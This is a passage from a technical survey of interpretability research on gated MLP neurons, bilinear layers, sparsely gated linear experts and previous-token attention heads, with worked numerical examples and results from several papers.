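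*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) shows that models rely on the dip in at least some neurons. In each layer, the researchers picked the 1% of neurons whose gate readings were furthest from a normal distribution and set their negative gate readings to zero, which silences a neuron only where its gate is negative. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B all became worse at predicting text and much worse at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. As a control, the researchers did the same to the neurons whose readings were closest to a normal distribution. They had to change roughly 20% to 50% of each layer to harm prediction equally, and grammar remained largely intact. In Llama, the control did more damage on other benchmarks, raising the error rate by about 11 percentage points, compared with 4 for the original intervention.

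A second complication is that flipping the signs of the in and out vectors together changes nothing:

(−w_in · x) · (−w_out) = (w_in · x) · w_out

The sign of an out vector's token list is therefore arbitrary until we know the sign of the in vector. Flipping the gate vector does change the neuron, because Swish treats positive and negative inputs differently. The next section covers layers without the gate function, which don't have this asymmetry. Avrahamy and colleagues applied ROTATE to gate vectors rather than in vectors because the gate function's output is mostly positive, which makes the results simpler to interpret.

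The arbitrary sign is a problem for how Gurnee and colleagues defined prediction and suppression neurons, which depends on whether the out vector raises or lowers a small set of tokens. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze adapted the definition by checking whether the gate and in vectors point in similar directions, in which case positive activations should be more common. They don't consider this check very trustworthy, and it fails badly for one of the neurons below.

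### Six classes of neuron

The same paper proposes comparing a neuron's three vectors with one another instead of with the vocabulary. This requires no token dictionary and takes less than a minute per model.

To see why the comparison is informative, consider how a neuron changes the quantity that its own in vector reads. If we ignore normalization, the neuron's output changes that reading by

change in (w_in · x) = σ(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · (w_in · w_out)

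When the gate is positive, the neuron strengthens the input's component along w_in if w_in · w_out is positive and weakens that component if w_in · w_out is negative. Flipping the signs of w_in and w_out together changes neither the neuron's output nor w_in · w_out, so the sign of w_in · w_out is meaningful. The same flip reverses the sign of w_gate · w_out, so only the magnitude of that product is meaningful.

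Gerstner and Schütze compare the vectors by cosine, which does not depend on their lengths, and count a cosine as large if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. This gives six classes. The last column is calculated from their counts for the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Class | cos(in, out) | Size of cos(gate, out) | Share of OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.07% |
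| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | between | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | between | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

The running example uses one direction that means "the next token is *review*" and another that means "a verb is expected". In an enrichment neuron, all three weight vectors lie along the *review* direction, so the neuron adds more of that direction when the residual stream already contains it. A depletion neuron responds to the *review* direction and subtracts it.

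In the conditional classes, the in and out vectors lie along *review*, but the gate vector detects whether a verb is expected. When one is, a conditional enrichment neuron strengthens whatever the stream contains about *review*, including evidence against it, and a conditional depletion neuron weakens it. When there is weak evidence that a verb is not expected, the gate function is slightly negative and the two neurons swap roles.

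In a proportional change neuron, the gate and out vectors might lie along *review* while the in vector reads "a verb is expected". If *review* is present, the neuron adds more *review* when a verb is expected and subtracts some when it isn't, in proportion to the in vector's reading. An orthogonal output neuron writes a direction unrelated to the two it reads. For instance, when it reads both *review* and "a verb is expected", it might write a direction that means "this is an instruction".

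The definition leaves out the cosine between the gate and in vectors because, in clear-cut cases, the other two cosines determine it. Gerstner and Schütze call a neuron atypical when this cosine doesn't match the value the other two imply. For example, if the gate and in vectors are perpendicular and the out vector points halfway between them, the out vector has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so the neuron is an atypical enrichment neuron. Of the 260 enrichment neurons in OLMo-7B, 236 are atypical.

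### Neurons near the boundaries

The classes cover every neuron, whereas the output-based roles of Gurnee and colleagues cover less than 1% of OLMo-7B's neurons. But more than half of the neurons are in the orthogonal output class, and many of them aren't close to orthogonal. OLMo-7B's stream has 4,096 dimensions, in which two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A neuron with a cosine of 0.4 counts as orthogonal even though that is far above chance. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted the neurons by their cosines, they found no cluster around zero, and many orthogonal output neurons belonged to clusters centred above or below it.

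Very few neurons are close to the ideal cases at the other extreme either. Even in the conditional enrichment cluster, the cosine between the in and out vectors is clearly below 1, so these neurons add something related to what they read, along with more of what they read. For example, such a neuron might read "Ireland" and write "Dublin".

Six case studies in OLMo-7B, one for each class, add detail that the class labels omit. For each neuron, Gerstner and Schütze combined vocabulary projection with the texts that most activated it. They chose neurons with very readable out vectors, so these cases are probably clearer than average.

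The enrichment neuron behaves as its name suggests. All three of its vectors line up with *review*, and it activates most strongly at places such as the line break after an e-book's description, where reviews often follow. The conditional depletion neuron is more confusing because it promotes a word, *these*. Its in vector represents "minus *these*", so the direction it depletes is the absence of *these*. It activates when the model is leaning towards predicting words such as *today* or *nowadays*, where "these days" would also fit. The absolute cosine between its gate and out vectors is 0.4992, less than 0.001 below the threshold for unconditional depletion.

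In the orthogonal output neuron, the gate and in vectors respond to *here* and the out vector promotes *there*. The neuron activates most strongly on "here or". The in and out vectors have a cosine of only 0.07, even though *here* and *there* are related in meaning. A cosine measures only the angle between two vectors, so we still need tokens or texts to find out what the vectors mean.

### Enrichment in the earlier layers, depletion in the later ones

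Gerstner and Schütze classified every neuron in 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they treat as representative, 25% of neurons belong to one of the five classes other than orthogonal output, and the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11 of the model's 28 layers. More than 80% of the neurons in these five classes are conditional enrichment neurons. In the late layers, fewer neurons fall into the five classes, and those that do are often proportional change or depletion neurons.

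In all 12 models, the median cosine between the in and out vectors is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. Otherwise, the models differ in some large ways. In Yi-6B, conditional enrichment neurons make up 68% of the first layer, almost none of the layers that follow, and then about 25% of each layer from 11 to 17. OLMo-1B has many conditional depletion neurons just after the middle, with a peak of 17% in layer 9 of 16.

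To explain the pattern, Gerstner and Schütze draw on earlier research into factual recall, which found that when a model processes a subject's name, its early layers add related attributes to the stream and later layers extract the one needed to continue the text. Conditional enrichment neurons could do the first step, since they are in roughly the right layers and write something similar to what they read. For example, one neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B activates on "Thailand", and its out vector aligns with the embeddings of "Thailand", "Buddha" and "Buddhist". Depletion neurons in the last layers might then remove attributes that aren't needed to predict the next token.

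This is still a hypothesis. The paper's evidence is the location and geometry of the neurons, and examples like "Thailand" that the researchers picked without a systematic procedure. They planned to test the hypothesis with ablation experiments. If it is right, removing conditional enrichment neurons from the early-middle layers should damage factual recall more than removing other neurons from the same layers.

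### Double checking

In most neurons, the gate and in vectors are close to perpendicular. As we might expect, some of these neurons combine two different properties, such as those that detect one particular token following another. In others, Gerstner and Schütze found that the gate and in vectors seem to represent the same concept. They call this double checking. In the neuron that activates on "here or", the two vectors have a cosine of −0.03, yet *here* is among the top tokens for both.

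This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) represents a token, both vectors will give that token a high score.

Gerstner and Schütze think a neuron detects a concept more precisely when its gate and in vectors point in different directions. If both vectors are (1, 0), the neuron has a strong positive activation wherever the first coordinate of the stream is large and positive, whatever the second one is. If the gate vector is (1, 0) and the in vector is (0, 1), both coordinates have to be positive, which halves the region where the neuron can have a strong positive activation. A stream vector that resembles the concept in only one respect then doesn't produce one.

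However, a partial match can produce a strong negative activation, which reverses the neuron's output instead of silencing it. For the stream vector (1, −1), the gate reading is positive and the in reading is negative, so the neuron subtracts its out vector. A neuron in layer 25 of OLMo-7B may work this way. All three of its vectors relate to cities, and it activates on "Paris". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that when the gate vector detects a city but the in vector doesn't, the neuron promotes related meanings that aren't cities, since "Paris" can also refer to the French government.

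It isn't clear how common double checking is. The paper identifies shared concepts by reading token lists for a limited number of neurons, and the small cosines don't need a special explanation because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In two of its other examples, the *these* neuron and a conditional enrichment neuron for *well*, the cosines between the gate and in vectors are 0.50 and 0.48. Those vectors overlap considerably, so it is less surprising that they respond to similar tokens.

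### Measuring the signs with GLUScope

How often each sign combination occurs depends on the text, so we can't determine it from the weights alone. Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to measure it. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens from its training data and counted the four combinations for every neuron. For each combination, they also recorded the average and the 16 most extreme values of the gate reading, its Swish value, the in reading and the final activation. The website has pages for a few neurons, each with a table of these statistics and the texts that produced the extreme values. The GLUScope collection on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, now also includes activation data for Gemma-2-2B.

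One of the two case studies by Gerstner and Schütze is about a depletion neuron in the last layer. Its out vector lines up with *again*, while its gate and in vectors line up with "minus *again*". (In the 2025 paper, the in and out vectors have the opposite signs, which describes the same neuron.) The gate reading was positive and the in reading negative in 67.7% of cases, even though the gate and in vectors have a cosine of 0.72. With that cosine, the two readings would have the same sign about 75% of the time if stream vectors pointed in all directions equally often. Real stream vectors are evidently concentrated in some directions so strongly that the cosine was misleading here.

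In those cases the neuron suppresses *again*, and in the strongest examples the next word is usually an adverb such as *meanwhile*, *instead* or *later*. The neuron may be keeping the model from predicting *again* in place of these similar words. When both readings are positive, the neuron promotes *again*, but the texts have no obvious connection with the word. In the strongest example, the neuron activates on "door", and the next word is "often". One possible reason, given in the 2025 paper, is superposition. Unrelated contexts may happen to produce a stream vector near "minus *again*", which the neuron would then correct.

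The clearest pattern appeared when both readings were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. The strongest examples are on tokens such as "once", where *again* is a likely next word. The residual stream already points towards *again* there, so both readings are negative. Swish turns the negative gate reading into a small negative number, and multiplying that by the other negative reading gives a positive result. The depletion neuron therefore strengthens the *again* direction, which it usually depletes.

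These activations never exceed 1.58, while the two combinations with a positive gate reach 3.48 and −5.12, so a tool that listed only the strongest activations would have missed them. Since Swish is never below −0.28, the in reading behind the largest of these activations was about −5.7 or lower.

In the other case study, which covers the whole model, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between the cosine of a neuron's in and out vectors and how often its gate reading is positive. Neurons that look like enrichment neurons therefore tend to have a negative gate more often, and a negative gate turns enrichment into depletion.

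Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, measured how much the gates matter in OLMo-1B. They calculated how each neuron's output responds to small changes in the stream, averaged over a sample of text, and checked whether the neuron reinforces or opposes the direction it responds to. In the first layer, the in and out vectors point in opposing directions in only about one neuron in 200. With the gates included, all but about one in 200 neurons opposed their input, because the gates in this layer are slightly negative on most text, which reverses the effect of the weights.

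This mismatch developed during training. In the first quarter of OLMo-1B's layers, the share of neurons whose gate function was negative on average rose from 18% early in training to 84% at the end, while agreement between the two measures fell from 80% to 17%. When Oh and colleagues left out the positions with a negative gate, agreement rose to at least 90% in every gated model they tested. In the small and medium-sized GELU models they trained without gating, the weights gave the right sign for 96% to 99% of neurons.

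These results also weaken a contrast that Gerstner and Schütze drew with older models. Gurnee and colleagues found that in GPT-2, which has no gating, neurons that write against their input are mostly in the earlier layers. Gerstner and Schütze inferred that gated models have a quite different internal structure. But the early neurons of OLMo-1B also mostly write against their input when they are judged by average behaviour instead of weights alone.

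The hypothesis about factual recall could still be right, because an average over all text can hide what a neuron does on the few tokens it responds to most. Suppose the gate function of a conditional enrichment neuron gives 3 on one token in a hundred and −0.1 on the rest. The gate's average is about −0.07, so the neuron would tend to oppose its input, even though it strongly enriches the stream on that one token.

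## Gated layers built so that their weights can be read

Researchers can't fully predict a SwiGLU neuron's behaviour from its weights, so some train networks whose gated layers have no gate function. They can then calculate from the weights exactly what these layers do.

Without the gate function, a gated layer computes

W_out ((W x) ⊙ (V x))

where W and V take the place of W_gate and W_in. This is called a bilinear layer. It is still nonlinear, since doubling x quadruples the output, but multiplication is its only nonlinear step. Shazeer had already tested it in 2020 as one gated layer among several. The idea of using it to make transformers easier to interpret comes from Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*.

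### Why the gate function blocks exact analysis

Suppose a neuron's input can contain three features. Feature A adds 2 to the gate reading and 1 to the in reading, B adds −3 and 1, and C adds 1 to the gate reading only. The gate function is ReLU, to keep the numbers simple. The table shows how much the neuron's activation changes when C is added to the other features.

| Already present | Change with a ReLU gate | Change without a gate function |
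|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 |
| B | 0 | +1 |
| A and B | 0 | +2 |

With the gate function, the effect of feature C when A and B are both present is not the sum of its effects with each alone, so a full description would have to cover every combination of features that can occur together. Without the gate function, the effects do add up, and it is enough to know how each pair of features interacts. Sharkey shows that this holds for any number of features.

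Swish causes the same problem. Its power series is z/2 + z²/4 − z⁴/48 + …, and the neuron multiplies this by the in reading. The first term gives products of two features, the second gives products of three, and later terms give products of five or more. A bilinear neuron gives only products of two.

### Rewriting the layer as a sum of squares

To read a bilinear layer, we choose an output direction u and ask how far the layer pushes the stream along it. In the last layer, u might be the unembedding vector of "swim". If neuron a has reading vectors w_a and v_a and out vector o_a, the push is

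Σ_a (u · o_a)(w_a · x)(v_a · x) = xᵀ B x, where B = Σ_a (u · o_a) w_a v_aᵀ

The entry of B in row i and column j is the weight on the product x_i x_j. Since x_i x_j equals x_j x_i, only the sum of entries (i, j) and (j, i) matters, and we can replace both with their average. This gives the symmetrized matrix ½(B + Bᵀ), which produces the same output as B for every x. From here on, B means the symmetrized matrix.

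For any symmetric matrix we can find a set of perpendicular directions of length one, the eigenvectors e_i, each with a number λ_i, its eigenvalue, such that

xᵀ B x = Σ_i λ_i (e_i · x)²

Written in terms of B's eigenvectors, the expression has no products of different coordinates. Each eigenvector contributes the square of the input's component along it, multiplied by its eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue pushes the output along u, and a negative one pushes it against u. Keeping only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best approximation to B with that number of terms. The decomposition is exact until we drop terms, and we can compute it from the weights without running the model on text.

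Doing this for every output dimension gives a stack of matrices, or third-order tensor. For a stream of 512 dimensions and 2,048 neurons, the tensor has 134 million entries, about 43 times as many as the three weight matrices it comes from, so working with one output direction at a time is easier.

### An "and" becomes a difference of two squares

The smallest interesting case is a single neuron with reading vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which computes x₁x₂. Its matrix B has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so

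x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²) / 4

| x₁ | x₂ | (x₁ + x₂)²/4 | (x₁ − x₂)²/4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two squares cancel when only one feature is present, and only the first remains when both are. An "and" of two features therefore appears as two eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign. The last row shows a side effect of dropping the gate function. Two negative readings now activate the neuron fully, while they would activate a SwiGLU neuron only weakly.

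For a single neuron with reading vectors w and v, the only eigenvalues that can be nonzero are ½(w · v ± ‖w‖‖v‖). If w and v are perpendicular, these two eigenvalues are equal in size and opposite in sign. If w and v are the same, one of the two is zero and the neuron computes the square of its input's dot product with w.

### Image classifiers

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, began with images because they could map an eigenvector back to pixels and look at it. They trained small classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing. Each classifier had a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and an unembedding vector for each class, which they used as the output direction for that class.

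Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors mostly respond to shapes that a 5 doesn't have, such as an upward curve in the top right. The top eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept ten eigenvectors per digit in a model with 300 dimensions, and accuracy fell by less than 1%.

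Pictures that look right to a person are weak evidence, but Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer. In a public challenge from 2023, researchers had to find the rule a network used to sort MNIST images into two groups. The rule was whether an image resembled either a particular "1" or the photographic negative of that "1". An earlier solution combined several methods and relied on the dataset and a hint.

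Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was large, and its eigenvector was the target image. The task suits the method unusually well, since a squared reading is large for both an image and its negative. They had to add constants to the layer's two readings because the network needed a threshold and didn't learn one well from products alone. They couldn't analyse the original network this way because it isn't bilinear.

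They then used eigenvectors to construct masks, without any training or runs of the model. Adding a mask to an image of another digit makes the classifier mistake it for a 3. The masks lowered accuracy considerably more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, which is evidence that the classifier relies on these directions. In a model trained without noise on its inputs, the eigenvectors had large values at the edges of the image, which digits rarely reach. Masks confined to those edge pixels also caused errors, so the overfitting visible in the weights did affect the model's predictions.

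### Token pairs in a one-layer language model

The MLP in a one-layer transformer receives only the current token and what the attention heads have copied, so a bilinear MLP there computes with pairs of tokens, and we can look up each pair in B. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg did this for a model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For one attention head, they ranked pairs of attended and current tokens by how much they raise the output for a quotation mark. In 99 of the top 100 pairs, the attended token was a verb of speech such as "said" or "shouted" and the current token was a comma or colon. Each entry in B depends on both tokens, so a bilinear MLP could also correct errors such as "keep … in bay", which a single attention head cannot avoid.

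When Pearce, Dooms and Rigg used the unembedding vector of "swim" as the output direction, several eigenvectors responded to contexts where any verb would fit, so they subtracted the average vector of nine other verbs. One positive eigenvector then responded to aquatic animals, and one negative eigenvector responded to rain, puddles and baths. Another strong negative eigenvector lowered the prediction of "swim" in contexts with swimming-related words. The researchers guess that it cancels cruder predictions that the attention heads have already added to the residual stream.

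### Feature interactions in deeper models

Token directions are less useful in the middle of a deep model. For a six-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters, Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the MLPs' inputs and outputs. Here the direction u comes from an output feature. For two input features f and g, the number fᵀ B g measures how strongly they drive that output feature together.

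The main example is an output feature that is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Two groups of input features drive it. One group detects negation, and the other makes negative words such as "bad" more likely. Features from one group have strong positive interactions with features from the other, but neither group has much effect alone. The output feature therefore turns an expected "bad" into "good" after a negation. Its two outlying eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66, close to the equal and opposite pair of the x₁x₂ neuron.

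An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activation, so it accounts for about 44% of the variance. The correlation was 0.76 at large activations. The "and" is evidently important to the feature's activation, but much of the variation comes from elsewhere. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

A broader test covered the TinyStories model and two models trained on web text, with 162 and 335 million parameters. For output features at about two thirds of each model's depth, one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. These figures cover only inputs on which the feature was active, so they don't measure how often the approximation would wrongly predict activity. Correlations were generally lower on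 the other inputs.

The result also depended heavily on the autoencoder. In a separate experiment on the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error barely changed. How simple the weights look therefore depends on the choice of features, which come from data.

### What dropping the gate function costs

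Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear and SwiGLU layers in six-layer TinyStories models. After training on the same amount of data, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model had a loss of 1.321. The SwiGLU model needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss. But bilinear layers were faster to train, and with equal training time the bilinear model's loss was 1.337 and the SwiGLU model's was 1.336.

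The gap also seems small in larger models. Riggs (2026), in *tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained models with about 500 million parameters and found bilinear and SwiGLU layers "basically the same". Riggs also replaced the softmax in attention with a product of two linear attention patterns, so almost the whole model was multiplication and addition. That version needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Small models with the same change did much worse, which Riggs attributes to settings tuned for ordinary attention at that size. None of these comparisons tested models near the size of a frontier model.

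### Perpendicular eigenvectors and overlapping features

The eigenvectors of a single matrix B are always perpendicular, but features in superposition are not. Suppose a layer responds to two features, f = (1, 0) and g = (0.71, 0.71), which are 45 degrees apart, and computes

(f · x)² + (g · x)²

The eigenvalues are 1.71 and 0.29. The first eigenvector points exactly halfway between f and g, and the second is perpendicular to it. Neither eigenvector is one of the features, even though the decomposition is exact.

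Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expect this to matter more in language than in images, because any one text contains few of the features a model represents, so unrelated features can share an eigenvector without interfering much. They found some mixing in their one-layer model, where the top eigenvector for "swim" responded both to phrases like "love to" and to putting on clothes, as in "swimsuit". They suggest separating these mixed features with dictionary learning, the method behind sparse autoencoders.

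A second difficulty is that each decomposition describes only one output direction. In a shallow model the unembedding supplies meaningful directions, but in a deeper one researchers have to find them with autoencoders, so the analysis still depends on text. Pearce and colleagues tried to avoid this with a singular value decomposition, which finds the most important output directions directly from the tensor. For MNIST, the top direction roughly separated digits with a prominent vertical line from those with a horizontal one. They didn't find the results more interpretable than those for individual digits.

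### Terms multiply with depth

A bilinear layer's output contains products of two input coordinates. A second layer multiplies two of those outputs, which gives products of four, and L layers give products of up to 2^L. To decompose such a stack, we can treat each eigenvector of the last layer as an output direction for the layer below, and repeat this down to the first layer. With d dimensions, this produces d^L eigenvectors in the first layer for every output, or about 18 quadrillion for six layers of 512 dimensions.

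The analysis is still manageable with two layers. In a two-layer digit classifier, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found that the evidence for a 6 included sharp strokes specific to that digit, while the evidence against it included vague shapes resembling a 6. They think this helps the model reject other digits that look like a 6. But they think the full decomposition is unlikely to be useful for very large models or realistic ones with attention.

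However, some calculations don't require writing out all the terms. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) treats a stack of bilinear layers as a tree in which each layer's small tensor appears many times, so a researcher only has to store one copy per layer. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to compare two entire models from their weights. Its score is the cosine similarity between the full tensors, calculated layer by layer, and equals 1 only if the two models compute the same function up to a positive factor.

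Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the tensor score by training a backdoor into a classifier of house-number photographs, so that it read any image with a small black diamond as a 9. They compared saved versions of the model from before and after the change and measured how sharply each score separated the two groups. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a separation of 0.09, comparing the weight matrices directly gave 0.15, and the tensor score gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but that requires knowing the trigger. The tensor score detected and partly located a change that ordinary tests would miss, but this falls far short of explaining what a deep model computes. The model had only one bilinear layer, and the researchers acknowledge that they demonstrated detection more thoroughly than tracing a change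 to the components behind it.

### Converting models that have a gate function

Most deployed models keep the gate function, so exact analysis doesn't apply to them. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg tried to convert one such model, TinyLlama-1.1B, which was trained on 3 trillion tokens, to use bilinear layers. The function z · sigmoid(βz) is Swish when β is 1 and z/2 when β is 0, so lowering β to 0 turns a SwiGLU layer into a bilinear one. They fine-tuned the model with β set to 0. Lowering β gradually instead led to the same final loss.

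| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2.559 |
| Original, fine-tuned | 105 million | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |

The bilinear versions beat the original model without fine-tuning only because the fine-tuning text differed from the original's training data. Against the fine-tuned original, which is the fair comparison, the bilinear model was worse by 0.156 after the same number of tokens and by 0.060 after almost five times as many. Pearce and colleagues later reduced the gap to about 0.05 in a run of 400 million tokens, compared with an original given the same fine-tuning.

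Conversion therefore takes little compute compared with training a model from scratch. But the workshop paper warns that fine-tuning may change the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways, so reading the converted weights doesn't tell us how the original works. The paper recommends using the bilinear version as well as studying it.

Belrose and colleagues (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, approximate a model's MLPs with quadratic functions without changing the original model. They can decompose these functions into eigenvectors in the same way. This works on conventional layers, but the eigenvectors give an exact description only of the approximation, not of the model itself.

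### Selecting a few linear neurons

Developers would have more reason to adopt a readable layer if it also performed better. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, proposes one that has no gate function but uses only a few of its neurons for each token. For an input z, it computes

Σ g_i · (w_in,i · z) · w_out,i, summed over the selected neurons i

Here g_i is neuron i's score. To select the neurons, a small network compresses z to 128 numbers and turns these into two short lists of scores. Each neuron corresponds to one entry from each list, and its score combines the two. With 12,544 neurons, for example, the network calculates only 224 list entries. It then selects the eight neurons with the highest scores. The full layer runs 16 such groups in parallel, so it uses 128 neurons per token.

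The layer is linear if we hold the scores fixed, much as an attention head is linear if we fix its attention weights. The scores are also readings of z, so each selected neuron multiplies two readings, like a bilinear neuron. We can't fully analyze the layer from its weights alone, because the selection of neurons depends on the whole input.

Schug compared this layer with a standard MLP, SwiGLU and two mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token uses only some of several smaller networks. All models trained on the same web text, with four computing budgets and up to 4 billion parameters. The new layer lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, across the budgets. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, adding Swish to the selected neurons raised perplexity from 18.19 to 20.64, apparently because the selection provides enough nonlinearity by itself. However, the budgets count arithmetic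 operations, and current hardware is better suited to dense layers, so equal budgets don't mean equal training time.

For the interpretability study, Schug trained a four-layer model on TinyStories and compared which neurons it selected for different tokens. The model selected similar sets of neurons for "dog" and other animals, and for "Max" and other names. For "wore", even the closest-matching tokens were distant and had no apparent connection with the word.

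Schug then tested whether the selections affect the recall of facts from the stories, such as "The turtle was slow". While the model processed "The turtle was", Schug replaced its neuron scores with those from the same sentence about a different noun, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the other noun's adjective. The swap changes which neurons the model uses, and how strongly, without directly replacing the data they process.

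The effects were moderate, possibly because the embeddings also store some of these associations. Replacing the scores at the noun had a larger effect than replacing them at "was", which suggests that the model retrieves the association as soon as it reads the noun. When Schug changed one layer at a time, the second layer mattered most, but changing all four together had a much larger effect, so recalling that turtles are slow seems to depend on neurons in several layers, even in a model this small.

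## How an attention head finds the previous token

Previous-token heads are a good place to start tracing behaviour back to weights, because their behaviour is easy to recognize and comes from a single matrix product, the QK circuit. These heads need information about position, which models encode in different ways, so two heads with nearly identical attention patterns can have quite different weights.

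### Averaging along the diagonals

An attention pattern is a table with a row for each attending position and a column for each attended one. The entries for "one position back" lie on the diagonal just below the main diagonal, so we can score a head by averaging that diagonal:

previous-token score = average of A_i,i−1 over all positions i, and then over many texts

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, define the same score for any offset and count a head as attending to that offset if its score reaches a threshold κ. They measured scores on 500 texts of 6,000 tokens each for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and set κ to 0.1. Textbook previous-token heads score far higher, close to 1.

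The threshold of 0.1 is also easier to meet on shorter texts. A head that spreads its attention evenly would score about 0.21 on texts of ten tokens and pass, but only about 0.0014 on texts of 6,000 tokens.

In GPT-2 small, 69 of the 144 heads have higher average attention one position back than at any other offset, so nearly half of the heads are previous-token heads by the loosest definition. Their strength varies enormously. L3H3 (layer 3, head 3, counting from zero) gives the previous token about twice as much attention as all other positions combined, while L4H11 gives it about a hundred times as much. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) also identifies L4H11 as having the stronger pattern of two previous-token heads in a known GPT-2 circuit. Below L4H11, there is no obvious cutoff between previous-token heads and other heads.

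Cheng and colleagues left the first four positions out of their averages because many heads give the start of a text a large share of attention, whatever tokens are there. According to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), this happens in GPT-2 because, from layer 4 onwards, the first position's key lines up with the query bias, a constant that the head adds to every query. Almost any query therefore matches that key.

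Cheng and colleagues repeated the measurement on random tokens to check that the pattern doesn't depend on meaning. Most of the heads they had found kept at least half of their original score, and many scored higher.

### Learned position vectors

GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token embedding. If t_i is the token embedding at position i and p_i is the position vector, a first-layer head's score, ignoring normalization and scaling, is

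(t_i + p_i)ᵀ W_QK (t_j + p_j) = t_iᵀ W_QK t_j + t_iᵀ W_QK p_j + p_iᵀ W_QK t_j + p_iᵀ W_QK p_j

Only the last term compares two positions without involving any token. The obvious way to build a previous-token head is to make this term largest when j = i − 1, so each position's query matches the previous position's key. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) isolated this term in GPT-2 and found it favours local attention in many heads, especially in early layers.

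However, GPT-2 small's main previous-token heads don't seem to rely on precise matching. A researcher tested this by replacing the position vectors in each group of ten neighbouring positions with their average. If the heads looked up the previous position's vector, they could no longer distinguish that position from the others in its group. But the model's output and the attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 barely changed, and performance began to break down only with groups of 50 to 100.

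The heads must therefore get precise positions from somewhere else, probably from the causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones. Each position can attend to one more token than the position before it, so an early head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens will produce a slightly different output at each position. Later heads can use these differences to tell positions apart.

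To test this, the researcher left the position vectors intact but stopped every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11's pattern, so the head depends on the output of earlier layers. The test doesn't distinguish the effect of evenly spread attention from that of other information those layers might copy from the previous position.

We can also look at this information directly by giving the model one token repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the average residual stream. What remains at each position is mostly information about position, and it hardly depends on which token we repeat. In GPT-2 small, the remainder forms a helix, though not the same one as the original position vectors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that some early heads in GPT-2 write position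 along a smooth two-dimensional curve, in directions that the original vectors don't use. Position accounts for 90% to 99% of the variance in what these heads write, so a later QK circuit can read it without picking up much about the tokens.

### Preferring later positions but not the current one

The researcher gives a three-part explanation of how L2H2 and similar early heads use this information. Near the current position, later positions get higher scores. The causal mask removes everything after the current token. The head also gives a lower score to any token that matches the current one, which rules out the current token itself and leaves the previous token with the highest score.

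Here is a made-up example at position 5, where each step forward adds 1 to the score and matching the current token subtracts 3:

| Attended position | Score from position | Penalty for a match | Total | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 22% |
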